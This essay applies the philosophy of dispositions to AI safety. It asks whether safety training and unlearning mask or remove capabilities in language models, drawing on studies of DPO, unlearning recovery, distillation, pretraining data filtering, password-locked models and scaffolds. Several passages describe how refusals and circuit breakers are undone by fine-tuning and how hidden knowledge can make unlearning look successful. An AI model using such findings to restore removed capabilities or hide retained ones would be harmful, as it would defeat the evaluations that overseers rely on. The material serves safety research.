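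In *On dispositional masks*, Turyn repeats the objection that nobody could list everything that might block a response, and adds that some things only make the response less likely. Turyn thinks that if bubble wrap lowers a glass's chance of breaking from 100% to 10%, it masks the glass's fragility even when the glass breaks anyway. Similarly, safety training often makes a dangerous answer less likely without making it impossible.

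Lewis's way of specifying the stimulus has a further problem with trained refusals. One can add the absence of an antidote to the stimulus because the antidote is separate from the poison. But a trained refusal is in the model's own weights, so "asked without having been trained to refuse" describes a different model, not a way of asking this one. If safety training masks a capability, the mask is therefore part of the model itself.

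### Whether a mask can be inside the thing it masks

Handfield and Bird argue that a thing's disposition can't be masked by something inside the thing itself, at least if the mask is permanent. They compare two people, Joon and Jim. Joon's body doesn't make lactase, the enzyme that breaks down the lactose in milk, so milk normally makes him uncomfortable. He sometimes mixes lactase into his drink and feels fine, but he is still lactose intolerant. Jim's body makes its own lactase, so he isn't lactose intolerant. Nobody would say that he has the condition along with a natural antidote that masks it.

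On this view, a model trained to refuse dangerous requests is like Jim, whereas a model behind an external content filter is more like Joon. The first model is not disposed to answer such requests, even if its weights still contain part of what it would need to answer them.

Handfield's explanation is that when people ascribe a disposition to a thing, they mean that its whole internal state would produce the response. Anything added to the thing that interferes with the response changes that state, so the thing no longer has the disposition. Choi proposes a test that gives the same result, which is whether some exact duplicate of the thing, under the same laws of nature, clearly has the disposition. The sorcerer's glass passes because its unguarded duplicates are clearly fragile, while a refusing model fails because every duplicate also refuses. Choi's test assumes that the disposition is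 intrinsic, but Handfield thinks that this kind of internal interference removes extrinsic dispositions too. For example, a soldier without armour is vulnerable, but not if a spell on his body would make him grow scales before any blow landed.

Randolph Clarke disagrees. Kittle (2015) describes two of his examples in *Powers opposed and intrinsic finks*. In the first, a strong man acquires an internal property that drains his strength whenever he touches a heavy object. Clarke thinks the man is still strong until he touches one. The second comes from Clarke's childhood, when he broke free of the defenders in a game of American football, ran for the goal and dropped the ball. Clarke argues that he was able to score, but that his tendency to drop the ball masked this ability. Choi replies that Clarke just had a disposition to score some of the time. Turyn accepts this reply but offers drunkenness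 as a better example, since it is an internal state that interferes with a person's capacities.

Michael Fara allows internal masks only if they are temporary. Suppose someone gets a stomach ache from eating lemons unless they drink milk first. Fara says the milk temporarily masks the disposition, whereas an operation that permanently improved the person's digestion would remove it. Handfield and Bird are willing to accept this exception. A trained refusal lasts as long as the weights stay the same, so it seems closer to the operation than to the milk. Even on Fara's view, then, safety training would remove the disposition.

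Choi objects more generally to internal masks, arguing that if the strong man is still strong, then aluminium is disposed to rust and healthy birds are disposed to fall out of the sky. Aluminium has the kind of structure that disposes metals to rust, but a skin of aluminium oxide forms on its surface and protects it. A healthy bird is heavy enough to fall, but it stays up by flying.

Kittle replies that we have to specify the circumstances of a disposition as well as its stimulus and response. A metallurgist who tests metal rods at 10 to 20 degrees above absolute zero may say that a rod is disposed to break when dropped, and then deny this of the same rod in her kitchen. She is right both times, because she is talking about two different dispositions. Likewise, a bird that flies in ordinary air is disposed to fall in a vacuum.

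Dispositions also differ in strength. A player can be disposed both to score and to drop the ball if scoring on 30% of runs is enough for the first disposition and dropping the ball on 20% is enough for the second. But if a bird flies on 90% of occasions, it can be disposed to fall in the same circumstances only if falling on 10% of them is enough. Kittle holds that ascribing opposite dispositions to a thing is absurd only when both are strong and their circumstances are the same or one set of circumstances includes the other.

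On Kittle's account, a model that refuses 95 of 100 requests with a certain wording and answers the other five may have a strong disposition to refuse such requests and a weak one to answer them. With a different wording, its disposition to answer may be strong. This is a useful way to describe a refusing model because it avoids saying that the model is strongly disposed to answer the very requests it almost always refuses.

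Other defenders of internal finks give the example of a robot that carries a lethal electric charge but disconnects its battery whenever a living thing touches it. If someone removed the device that disconnects the battery, the robot would become deadly without gaining any new part. They conclude that the robot was disposed to electrocute people all along. They don't say the same of aluminium, because the only way to stop it from forming its protective skin is to turn it into a different material.

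By this standard, whether a refusal masks a capability depends on whether one could remove the refusal without changing the rest of the network. Removing it is easy to imagine if the refusal is in a separate adapter, but not after a developer has merged the adapter into the weights. Yet the merged network computes essentially the same function as before, so it would be odd if merging changed whether the model had the capability.

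Philosophers have not settled the question. Choi (2019), in *Reverse‐Cycle Intrinsic Finks*, called the debate ongoing.

### Disposed in opposite ways

Unlike Handfield and Bird, Lewis thought that one thing could be disposed in opposite ways at the same time. Suppose a glass has a brittle structure, B, and another internal property, B\*, that would make it lose B if anything struck it. B disposes the glass to break, because the glass would break if it were struck and kept B, but B\* disposes it not to break. The disposition to break is finkish, because a blow would remove its basis.

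In a refusing model, B might be its knowledge of chemistry and B\* its trained refusal. Lewis's reasoning doesn't apply to this case, because it depends on the glass losing B when something strikes it, and a dangerous request does not change a model's weights. The model keeps B and refuses anyway, just as a glass in packing material keeps its structure and doesn't break. Lewis's reformed analysis therefore implies that the model is *not* disposed to answer the request. His allowance for opposite dispositions covers internal finks but not internal masks.

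Handfield and Bird raise another difficulty, which they call the *privileging problem*. If a thing has opposite dispositions, one needs a reason to treat one of them as its real ability and the other as interference. For example, a pocket calculator with a ten-digit display can't add very large numbers. To say that its processor can add any two numbers, and that the display and memory get in the way, one needs a reason why the processor alone determines what the calculator can do, and not the processor and memory together. They think that there may be a good answer for the human brain, but that nobody has given one.

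A similar problem arises for a network. Someone who says safety training masks a capability treats one part of the weights as the capability and another as the mask. Training produced both parts, and the order of training alone does not justify the distinction. If developers first trained a model to add badly and then trained it to add well, nobody would say the later training masked its ability to add badly.

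### Whether the model tries

A capability may be a weaker property than a disposition. Handfield and Bird point out that a non-smoker is capable of smoking but not disposed to smoke. They think internal interference can remove capacities too, but the distinction suggests that safety training could also be described as removing a model's disposition to do something while leaving it capable of doing it.

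According to the conditional analysis of model abilities, a model can do what it reliably succeeds at when it tries. Its proponents apply this analysis to reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare pairs of answers, a second model learns to predict which they prefer, and its predictions become the scores used to train the first model. They argue that for most capabilities, this training changes how often a model tries, but not whether it would succeed if it did. On their view, a model trained to avoid hate speech could still write it, but would try to in far fewer situations.

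They point out that this training makes few updates to the weights compared with earlier training, and that common methods penalise large changes in the model's outputs. These are reasons to expect most skills to survive, but a small change to the weights can still damage a particular skill.

They also discuss a case that poses a problem for the analysis. Suppose safety training worked so well that no prompt could ever make the model try to write hate speech. The training would seem to have removed the ability. Yet it might still be true that the model would write hate speech if it tried, and the analysis would then count it as able to. Similarly, someone might be so afraid of water that they could never bring themselves to try to swim, even though they would swim well if they did.

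One solution is to require that the attempt be practically available to the model. One could measure availability by the probability that a language model produces a text that counts as an attempt, so availability would come in degrees. Since language models give almost every text some probability, "never tries" has to mean "tries with a probability too small to matter", and how small is small enough depends on what the attempt could do.

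An evaluator could not prove that a model always refuses dangerous requests just by counting refusals. If a model answered three in 10,000 such requests on average, it would still have about a 5% chance of refusing all 10,000 in a test. At that rate, a million requests would produce about 300 answers. The test also wouldn't cover kinds of request the evaluator hadn't thought of. In any case, the perfectly trained model remains hypothetical, because refusals can be undone.

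### What researchers find inside networks

Whether the basis of a capability survives safety training is partly an empirical question. Jain, Kirk and Lubana (2023), in *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks*, studied it with artificial tasks and found that fine-tuning rarely changed a model's underlying capabilities. It typically added a thin "wrapper" on top of them, which made them seem to have changed. When the models were trained further on a task that needed a wrapped capability, they began using it again after only a few training steps, which suggests that its basis was still there.

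Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, examined a more realistic case. They used *direct preference optimisation*, or DPO, which trains a model on pairs of continuations of the same text, one preferred (y⁺) and one rejected (y⁻). For each pair, training reduces the loss

−log σ(β[log(P(y⁺)/P₀(y⁺)) − log(P(y⁻)/P₀(y⁻))])

P is the probability the model now assigns to a continuation, P₀ is the probability the original model assigned to it, β is a constant, and σ is an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1. Before training, P equals P₀, so the loss is 0.69. If β is 1 and training doubles the probability of the preferred text and halves that of the rejected one, the loss falls to 0.22. The loss depends only on these probabilities, so lowering it doesn't require the model to lose whatever enabled it to write the rejected text.

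Lee and colleagues trained GPT-2 medium, a small model from 2019, on 24,576 pairs of continuations, one abusive and one inoffensive in each pair. On 1,199 prompts that tend to provoke abuse, the model's average toxicity score fell from 0.453 to 0.208, on a scale from 0 to 1. The original model continued "You are such a piece of" with a swear word, while the trained one continued it with "work".

To see how this happened, the team looked at individual neurons. Each neuron adds a vector mv to the network's intermediate results. The vector v is fixed by the weights and makes certain words more likely. The number m, the neuron's activation, depends on the text and is given by

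m = f(k · x)

where x is the intermediate result that reaches the neuron, k is another fixed vector, and f is a simple function. Some neurons had a v that promoted swear words. After training, their k and v were almost the same as before, but small changes elsewhere in the network had shifted x, so these neurons were less active. For example, suppose k is (1, −1) and f leaves positive numbers unchanged. If x shifts from (3, 2) to (2.6, 2.4), m falls from 1 to 0.2.

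Lee and colleagues concluded that the capability was "not removed, but rather bypassed". This resembles a mask, since the vectors that promote swearing remain and something else prevents their usual effect. But on Lewis's analysis, those vectors are only part of the basis for an abusive reply. The rest of the network also has to activate them, and the training changed how it does so.

Later work found that these neurons accounted for only a small part of the reduction in toxicity. Yang, Sondej and colleagues (2024), in *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?*, studied GPT-2 medium and three newer models with two to eight billion parameters. They set the most toxic neurons in each original model to their average activations after DPO. This reduced toxicity by only 2.5% to 24% as much as DPO did. Most of DPO's effect came from small changes in activation across many neurons. Slightly more than half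 of the neurons pushed less towards toxicity after DPO, and the rest pushed more.

Both papers found that training had barely changed the weights. But if its effect is spread across the network, there may be no separate mask to remove, whereas the robot had one. The privileging problem also becomes harder, because many neurons contribute to both abusive and polite replies.

Yang and colleagues also reduced toxicity without any training, by adjusting the neurons' activations while the model ran. With one setting, Llama 3.1 8B had a toxicity score of 0.241, the same as after DPO, though its text matched the reference passages less well. On Handfield and Bird's view, the adjusted model's weights are still disposed to produce abuse, like Joon with his added lactase, whereas the weights trained with DPO are much less so. Someone who copied the adjusted model's weights without the activation adjustments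 would therefore get the original, more abusive model, while copying the DPO-trained weights would preserve the effect of the training.

However, swearing takes little skill, and these experiments measured how often the models swore. The results are better evidence about a propensity than about a capability such as planning a cyberattack. The password-locked models of Greenblatt and colleagues are better evidence about complex skills, because the researchers could check that the hidden skill was still there.

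Refusal seems to be partly separable from a model's other abilities. According to *Trained on Harm, Still Refusing* (2026), Arditi and colleagues found that refusal in several models depends on a single direction in their intermediate results. Other researchers have examined how much the internal features involved in safety overlap with those involved in general capabilities. The more they overlap, the less refusal resembles a wrapper that leaves the model's other abilities unchanged.

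Training a model to refuse can also lower its performance on harmless tasks. *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (2026) describes training models to refuse both harmful requests and questions they lack the knowledge to answer. The models kept their general capability and factual accuracy when the safety training came last, but both fell substantially when it came first. The paper suggests that putting safety training first may have suppressed responses in general, in which case the models may still have had the knowledge despite their lower scores.

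Later training can affect refusals in a similar way. A model might refuse less because it no longer detects that a request is harmful, or because it detects this and answers anyway. *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning* (2026) supports the second explanation. The study built probes, simple classifiers that read a network's intermediate results, to separate harmful requests from harmless ones. It then applied the same probes to versions of the models trained further on harmless data.

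The probes could still tell harmful requests from harmless ones at the request tokens, even in versions that refused much less. The separation between the two shrank at the last token before the reply, most of all in the versions whose refusals had weakened. So part of the basis for refusing seems to have survived while its influence on the reply weakened. However, a probe can show only that information is present, not that the network uses it.

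### Model A

Model A's second round of training taught it to translate badly without the password. Handfield and Bird would presumably say that this removed its disposition to translate well on a plain request, while Clarke might say that it only masked the disposition. Both sides can agree that A is disposed to translate well when given the password. That disposition has a different stimulus, so it doesn't conflict with a disposition to translate badly on a plain request.

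Now suppose the developers had trained A to translate badly in response to every prompt. If they had succeeded completely, A would be like the model that could never try to write hate speech, and no prompt would distinguish it from a model that had lost the skill. But its weights might still contain the vocabulary and grammar it learned in the first round, and if so, a little more training might restore the skill. Unlearning methods, by contrast, aim to remove the knowledge itself.

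If A's developers kept a copy of the weights from before the second round of training, they could also check whether that round damaged the skill as well as hiding it. If A, given the password, translates new passages as well as the old copy does, the training probably left intact what those translations need. If A translates worse, either it has lost some of the skill or the password no longer brings all of it out.

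## What it takes to remove a capability from the weights

*Machine unlearning* is training meant to make a model lose particular knowledge or skills while keeping the rest. A model that still has a skill but doesn't use it may give the same bad answers as one that has lost it, so the answers alone can't show whether unlearning has worked.

For single facts, Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, define what success would be. The World Health Organization began in 1948. If unlearning has removed this fact, then the weights would have been no different, apart from chance effects of training, had the organization begun in 1949. In symbols,

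I(U(θ), Y) = 0

Y is the right answer, θ is the weights after the original training, and U(θ) is the weights after unlearning. I is the *mutual information*, the number of bits that one variable reveals about another. If 1948 and 1949 were equally likely beforehand, I is 1 bit when the weights determine which is right and 0 when they contain no information about it. The definition covers only facts that nobody could guess from more general knowledge.

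By this definition, containing a fact is an extrinsic property of the weights. An exact copy of the weights that arose by accident would answer "1948" just as reliably, but the true date would have had no influence on it. Of the two properties, the disposition to answer "1948" is the one that matters to a safety evaluator. Real weights come from training, so they rarely have one property without the other.

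### Comparing relearning speeds

If a treatment only hides a skill, a little training may bring it back, as it did with the password-locked models. If the treatment removes the skill, the model should need about as much training to regain it as a model that never had it would need to learn it.

Suppose models A and B have the same architecture and training data, except that only A's data included the language. A's developers try three treatments, X, Y and Z, each on a fresh copy of A. They then count how many translated sentences each model needs to reach a chrF++ score of 40. These figures are invented.

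| Model | Sentences needed |
|---|---|
| B, which never learned the language | 8,000 |
| A after treatment X | 200 |
| A after treatment Y | 3,000 |
| A after treatment Z | 7,800 |

After X, A needs only 2.5% as many sentences as B. Two hundred sentences contain little of a language's vocabulary, so most of what is needed to translate must have survived. Y seems to have left part of it, and the result for Z is consistent with nothing useful remaining.

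Without B's figure, an evaluator might have thought 3,000 sentences was a lot and concluded that Y had removed the skill. Deeb and Roger's main objection to measuring relearning time is that evaluators usually have no reliable baseline. To get one, they would have to train a second model from scratch without the material in question.

### Testing facts that the retraining left out

Deeb and Roger's method doesn't require B. They collected questions whose answers don't help with answering the others, such as questions about the years in which unrelated twentieth-century events happened. After making Llama 3 8B unlearn the answers, they retrained it on 628 of the questions and tested it on 157 others. Any answers that returned in the test must still have been in the weights, since the retraining didn't supply them.

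They tried three methods of unlearning. One trained the model to do worse on the chosen facts and well on other text, one disrupted its intermediate results on the chosen topics, and one trained it on wrong answers. They then calculated a *recovery rate*, which is the unlearned model's accuracy after retraining divided by the original model's accuracy after the same retraining. For facts that the model had learned in pretraining, the recovery rate was at least 88% with every method, as long as unlearning had reduced the model's accuracy on other material by no more than 5%. Even when one method was so strong that accuracy on other material fell to 25%, retraining recovered most of the facts.

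For birth years of invented people, however, which the researchers had taught the model by fine-tuning, the recovery rate was below 35% for two of the three methods. That may be close to complete removal, because a model that knows nothing still gets a quarter of four-option questions right by guessing. If the original model scored 80%, guessing would give a recovery rate of 31%. Deeb and Roger suspect that fine-tuning makes relatively superficial changes, which are easier to undo. Unlearning methods can therefore look better than they are when researchers test them on facts they have just taught the model.

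A low recovery rate doesn't prove that the information is gone. A network might hide each fact in a different place, so that recovering some facts would leave the rest hidden. To see how serious this problem was, the researchers built a model that they knew still contained the facts. They taught it birth years by changing only the first half of its layers, then made it unlearn some of them by changing only the second half. Accuracy fell to 35% on those birth years, while it was 82% on others. Retraining raised the 35% to 83%, so the test detected hidden facts even when only some had been hidden.

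The method suits facts better than skills. The parts of programming, for example, are not independent, so a model that practises some of them will get better at the rest whether or not it ever knew how to program.

### Copying the behaviour into a new network

*Distillation* trains one network, the student, to give the same probabilities as another, the teacher. Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, used it to separate what a network does from what it could easily relearn. Their training reduced the quantity

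D = Σ_i p_i log(p_i / q_i)

where p_i is the teacher's probability for token i and q_i is the student's. If the teacher gives two tokens probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 and the student gives them 0.5 each, D is about 0.37. It is zero when the two agree.

Researchers trained a small, 100-million-parameter network on equal amounts of English and Korean, and another with the same architecture on only the English text. They then trained the bilingual network to copy the English-only one on text in both languages, until their outputs were almost the same. No unlearning method that works on a model's outputs could do better. Yet when they fine-tuned both networks on Korean, the formerly bilingual one learned it much faster. The same happened with networks that had learned multiplication and division.

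The two networks computed nearly the same function on the comparison text, but they responded differently to training. The disposition to relearn Korean quickly under a given training procedure therefore belongs to the weights, not to the function. Someone who identifies a model with its function would have to count the two as almost the same model, although one still had much of the basis for Korean.

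A third network started from random weights, learned to copy the English-only one, and later learned Korean about as slowly as its teacher had. Lee and colleagues concluded that developers could apply an ordinary unlearning method to a model and then distil the result into a fresh network. The fresh network learns only from the model's outputs, so it can't learn anything those outputs don't reveal. In their experiments, distilled networks relearned the removed material much more slowly than models that had only been through unlearning, and in some cases almost as slowly as networks that had never seen it.

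How much distillation helped depended on how good the unlearning was. The best method left a model with 1.3% accuracy on multiplication and division and 80% on the addition and subtraction it was meant to keep. Distillation helped less after another method, which left a model with 6.8% and 62%. By the same reasoning, if A's developers had trained it to translate badly in response to every prompt and then distilled it, the student would presumably learn some of the language from the bad translations.

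Training a whole new network is expensive, so Lee and colleagues also tried damaging the old one and repairing it by distillation. Each weight θ becomes

(1 − α)θ + αβN

where N is random noise, β sets its strength, and α runs from 0, which changes nothing, to 1, which discards the old weight. With more damage the networks relearned more slowly, but repairing them took more computation. At its strongest setting, this method matched the resistance of a network trained without the material, for 60% to 80% of the computation. That is what one would expect if the hidden basis was in the old weights and survived until something destroyed them.

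### Leaving the subject out from the start

A developer can be most certain that a model lacks the basis for a capability if training never provided one. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, some on the full dataset and some on a version filtered to remove documents about weapons-related biology. Their stricter filter removed every document that contained at least two terms from a list, about 8% of the pretraining documents.

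The researchers tested the models on harmless questions that serve as a proxy for dangerous knowledge. Many were too easy to guess: always choosing the longest option gave 46% accuracy. The researchers therefore dropped questions that other models could answer from the options alone. On a version of the test that didn't show the options together, the filtered models did no better than chance. Filtering did not lower their scores on unrelated subjects.

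The team then fine-tuned the filtered models on 305 million tokens of scientific text about the missing subject, and the models remained resistant to relearning it after 10,000 steps. Existing safeguards added after pretraining typically fail within a few hundred. But 305 million tokens is only about 0.06% of the models' original training text, and O'Brien and colleagues say that running a few thousand more steps would cost an attacker little. Good data may be harder to get, since the team's text came from a collection that cost over $200,000 to make. A filtered model is like B, which could still learn the language from enough sentences.

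Slow relearning is good evidence here because it matches what the researchers know about the training data. It is weaker evidence when the training history is unknown, because a developer can make a network hard to fine-tune without removing anything. Deeb and Roger examined one such method, which adds noise to the network's internal representations of harmful material. After trying many training settings, they recovered as much accuracy as they got from fine-tuning the original model. Someone who had tried only a few settings might have wrongly concluded that the knowledge was absent. O'Brien and colleagues accept that their own results have the same limit, since a different attack might have recovered more.

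### When the prompt supplies what the weights lack

O'Brien and colleagues also wrote 1,000 questions, each with a matching passage that contained the answer. The filtered models did well when the passage was in the prompt. Reading it did not change their weights, so the knowledge was still missing from them. The models could still find an answer in a text, which B also does when it reads its grammar book.

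Filtering left models without the knowledge but able to use it when the prompt supplied it. Circuit breaking, which disrupts a network's intermediate results on chosen subjects, had the opposite effects. It kept models from answering even with the passage in the prompt, but it quickly stopped working when the team fine-tuned them on unrelated encyclopedia text. That text couldn't have taught them the biology, so they must have had the knowledge throughout. Models with both safeguards withstood more kinds of attack than models with either one, but none withstood fine-tuning combined with a passage in the prompt.

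Filtering also seems to work better on knowledge than on propensities. When other researchers removed abusive and harmful text from training data, some of the resulting models were easier to prompt into producing such text than models trained on the unfiltered data. O'Brien and colleagues suggest the difference arises because models learn precise scientific facts from a small set of documents, but need no specific knowledge to be abusive.

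### Hacking without the hacking data

A skill may depend on much more than the facts specific to it. In October 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot introduced Kimi K3.1 Pro, a model with about three trillion parameters, and said it would publish the weights by 4 November. Baptista (2026) reports in *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* that, to limit misuse, the company removed material related to cyberattacks from the training text and reinforcement learning tasks but kept general programming.

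*Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports the results of Moonshot's test of the ability to exploit real software flaws.

| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3, the predecessor | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81% |
| A similar version trained without the cuts | 90.5% |

The solve rate was 57.2 percentage points higher than K3's for the version without the cuts and 47.7 points higher for the released model. So the released model achieved about 83% of the improvement without the material that Moonshot removed. The released model, K3.1 Pro, also scored much higher than K3 in independent tests by the firm Artificial Analysis. *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (Franzen, 2026) reports that K3.1 Pro scored 95% on one cybersecurity measure, compared with 58% for K3, and 64% on another, compared with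 41%.

The most likely explanation is that exploiting a flaw mostly takes general skills, such as reading code, running programs and trying again after a failure. K3.1 Pro was much better than K3 at these. It scored 67% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, which tests whether a model can carry out long tasks on a computer, while K3 scored 13%.

But the model had already learned about hacking before the filtered training began. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes it as K3 with much more training on top, so it started with whatever K3 knew. The later training may have made that knowledge more useful without adding to it. The filter may also have missed some relevant material. To find out how much general skill contributes alone, someone would have to filter K3's original training data as well and then repeat everything that followed.

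In Lewis's terms, the basis for hacking probably has a specific part, such as knowledge of particular kinds of flaw, and a general part that also serves ordinary programming. Filtering and unlearning can reduce the specific part, but the general part is harder to remove because removing it would make the model worse at the work people want it for.

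## Capabilities that need tools and surrounding software

Suppose someone asks a language model for the total of ten million numbers stored in a file. The network can't open the file, and the numbers wouldn't fit in its prompt. But it can write a short program to add them up, and a scaffold with a code interpreter can run the program and return the total. Adding the interpreter doesn't change the weights, and the interpreter could not have answered the request alone.

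### When a whole can do what its parts cannot

Barack and Jaegle (2022), in *Extended Intelligence*, give three criteria for identifying the system that has a disposition:

1. No part of the system, and no smaller combination of its parts, has the disposition.
2. The system as a whole has it.
3. Some change to the system would stop the disposition from manifesting, but the unchanged system manifests it under some conditions.

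Their example is a battery, a copper wire and a bulb socket, which together are disposed to light a bulb when someone screws it in. The battery is disposed to produce current, the wire to conduct it and the socket to pass it to a bulb, but none of these is a disposition to light bulbs, and no pair of parts has that disposition either. The battery and wire, for example, have nowhere to put the bulb. The connected system does light bulbs and would stop if someone short-circuited it, so it meets all three criteria.

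A system for adding up the numbers might have five parts: the network, a tokenizer, a sampler that picks each token, a code interpreter, and a retry loop that sends any error back to the network and prompts it for a new program. The system needs each of the first four to produce a total, but it may not need the loop. Suppose each program the network writes has an independent 60% chance of working. If the loop detects every failure and allows five attempts in total, the chance of success is 1 − 0.4⁵, or about 99%.

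Which system has the capability depends on how reliable the capability has to be. If the disposition is to return the right total at least half the time, the other four parts already have it, so the five-part system fails the first criterion. If the disposition is to return the right total at least 95% of the time, only the whole system has it.

### Whether abilities belong to agents in their surroundings

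Barack and Jaegle define intelligence as the disposition to perform tasks and argue that it belongs to an agent together with its context. They describe three men with Alzheimer's disease, adapting an example by Andy Clark and David Chalmers. One finds his way around Manhattan with a notebook of directions. Another has no notebook but eventually reaches the museum he is looking for because the streets form a regular grid. The third has lost his phone in the woods and can only wander.

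Their argument relies on the claim that *autofinks*, things that have a disposition but themselves prevent it from manifesting, are impossible. If nothing outside a thing interferes and it still doesn't respond to the stimulus, then either it lacks the disposition or someone has drawn its boundary in the wrong place. The man in the woods doesn't find his way, so they conclude that the ability to navigate doesn't belong to him alone. By the same reasoning, the ability to total the file doesn't belong to the network alone.

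This test assumes that a thing with a disposition would respond to the disposition's stimulus. Martin's electro-fink was meant to disprove that assumption. Barack and Jaegle reply that we should judge things as they actually are, and actual wires don't have finks. But Lewis had pointed out that an ordinary circuit-breaker can do what the electro-fink does.

Even if the test is sound, its result depends on how one describes the stimulus. The network isn't disposed to return the total when asked for it. But it is disposed to write a working program when asked for one, and it doesn't need an interpreter to write it. Similarly, the battery is disposed to light a bulb *if someone connects the two through a wire and socket*. Barack and Jaegle treat the bulb as part of the stimulus, and one could treat the wire and socket the same way.

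They discuss a related objection that a plant needs carbon dioxide to produce oxygen, but carbon dioxide isn't part of the plant. They propose that something outside an agent belongs to the larger system only if the agent needs it for this type of task and not for tasks in general. By this test, the notebook is part of the system that navigates, but the oxygen the man breathes is not, because he needs oxygen for everything he does.

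For the network, this condition would include the interpreter but exclude the tokenizer and sampler, because every text task needs them. The rule that fixed scaffolding counts as part of the model tends to give the opposite answer. The condition may not even work for the plant, which needs carbon dioxide to produce oxygen but not to take up water. Barack and Jaegle accept that the condition won't settle every case.

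Their examples do show that a claim such as "this model can total the file" is incomplete unless it specifies the tools. But the network may still have abilities of its own, just as a sleeping pill is disposed to put people to sleep even while it is in its bottle.

### Powers that things have together

In *Finkish Dispositions*, Lewis calls two dispositions *partners* if they belong to different things and jointly produce a response, like those of the yellow disc and its viewer. The network is disposed to write programs that the interpreter can run, and the interpreter is disposed to run them. A thing can keep its disposition without ever getting a chance to manifest it, as a disc in killer yellow does. An interpreter is still disposed to run valid programs even if the network connected to it never writes one.

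Barbara Vetter goes further and attributes a power to the pair itself. On her account, a key and a door have a *joint potentiality* for the key to open the door. This potentiality is intrinsic to the pair because it depends only on what the key and door are like and how they are related. The key also has an *extrinsic* potentiality to open that door, which it would lose if someone changed the lock. Pickup (2016), in *Vetter on Varieties of Potentiality*, explains that a joint potentiality may concern all the things that share it, as when two people can play a duet, or only some of them. The network and interpreter could then have a joint potentiality to total the file, and each would have an extrinsic potentiality to help do so.

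George Molnar's view of the key suggests a reply. The intrinsic powers of the key and the door make it true that the key can open the door, so no further power is needed. Similarly, the network is disposed to write a certain program when it receives a certain text, and the interpreter is disposed to run that program. Vetter agrees that such intrinsic powers are enough to make the claim about the key true, but she sees no reason to deny that the key also has an extrinsic power.

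Molnar's approach explains why a copy of the weights would work equally well with another copy of the interpreter, and why a better network can improve the results when the tools stay the same. But what the whole system will do also depends on how its parts are connected. A battery, wire and socket lying loose in a drawer have the same dispositions as they do in a working circuit, but they produce no light. A list of the parts' dispositions also doesn't show how much of the system's success is due to each part.

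Vetter compares the powers of individual things to forces that combine into a single resultant force, but she doesn't say exactly how powers combine in general. Pickup notes that this is because some joint powers might be emergent, meaning that the individuals' powers don't fully account for them.

### Experiments that change the scaffold or the model

Researchers can measure a scaffold's effect by keeping the weights fixed and changing the software around them. *Same Model, Different Harness* (Sydney Lewis, 2026) compared two scaffolds ("harness" is another word for scaffold) on 169 programming tasks, using a model that could take in only 20,480 tokens at a time. The first scaffold kept the whole conversation in order. The second shortened old tool results as space ran out and responded when the model repeated itself or stalled. The model completely solved 43 tasks with the first scaffold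 and 72 with the second.

*Agents' Last Exam* (2026) compares the effects of models and scaffolds on performance in professional tasks, such as preparing financial workbooks. The table shows the share of tasks the systems completed in full.

| Held fixed | Varied | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenClaw scaffold | Model | 4.3% | 21.1% |
| GPT-5.5 | Scaffold | 19.1% | 24.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Scaffold | 13.2% | 20.4% |

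The paper concludes that the choice of model made roughly three times as much difference as the choice of scaffold. But that ratio depends on which models are included. The three best models in OpenClaw scored between 15.1% and 21.1%, a six-point range similar to the ranges for scaffolds. Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard* concludes instead that the choice of scaffold affects overall performance more than anything else. Its evidence is a software repair test in which changing the scaffold made a difference of up to 11% for GPT-5 and 15% for Kimi K2 Thinking.

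The same change of scaffold can also affect models differently. In *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, Starace (2026) tested five models in three scaffolds on questions that require web searches, file reading and multi-step reasoning. On the harder questions, Claude Opus 4.7 scored 56% in a simple loop of reasoning and acting, and 84% in a scaffold that divided planning, acting and checking between separate roles. These figures exclude attempts spoiled by a software fault, and counting those as failures reduces the gap to 14 points. The simple loop also had different tools, so its structure may not explain the whole gap. GPT-5.5's scores varied by only 6 points across the three scaffolds. Starace had predicted that more capable models would depend less on the scaffold, but on these questions the most capable Anthropic model gained the most.

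Some apparent effects of scaffolds may be due to chance. Liu and Han (2026), in *What Does a Harness Buy?*, ran seven models in three coding scaffolds and repeated many of the runs with nothing changed. On 45 hard tasks, switching scaffolds typically changed 13% of outcomes, and so did rerunning the same scaffold. On a larger set of tasks, the data ruled out a difference of more than five points in eight of twelve comparisons between scaffolds.

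But Liu and Han found large effects for particular pairings. Qwen3.8-27B scored 8 to 9 points lower with the OpenCode scaffold than with the other two on the larger set, while DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash scored 14 points higher with OpenCode than with one of the others on the hard tasks. Qwen's lower score was associated with replies that were cut off at the maximum length, which OpenCode did not continue. A model that wrote shorter replies, or a scaffold that let Qwen finish, would have avoided this problem.

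A tool can also give the model the answer. In early runs with web access, the DeepSeek and Qwen models downloaded the published repair in 71% of attempts. Liu and Han discarded these runs and cut off web access. Finding a published repair takes some skill, but not the skill the test was meant to measure.

### Why the credit does not divide neatly

Suppose a scaffold gives model B a tool for looking up passages in the grammar book, so the book no longer has to be in its prompt. A smaller model gets the same tool. The table shows invented scores for the percentage of sentences each model translates acceptably.

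| Model | Without the tool | With the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Smaller model | 0 | 20 |
| Model B | 0 | 60 |

A developer who starts with the smaller model and no tool can gain 60 points by switching to B and adding the tool. If the developer switches models first, the switch adds nothing and the tool then adds 60 points. If the developer adds the tool first, the tool adds 20 points and the switch adds the other 40. The tool's contribution therefore seems to be either 60 points or 20, and the model's either 0 or 40, depending on the order of the changes.

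The tool adds 20 points to the smaller model's score, and switching to B without the tool adds none. If the two effects added up, B with the tool would score 20. The remaining 40 points of its actual score come from the combination. Averaging over the two orders in which the tool and B can be introduced would credit the tool with 40 points and the model with 20, but this splits the combined effect equally by convention.

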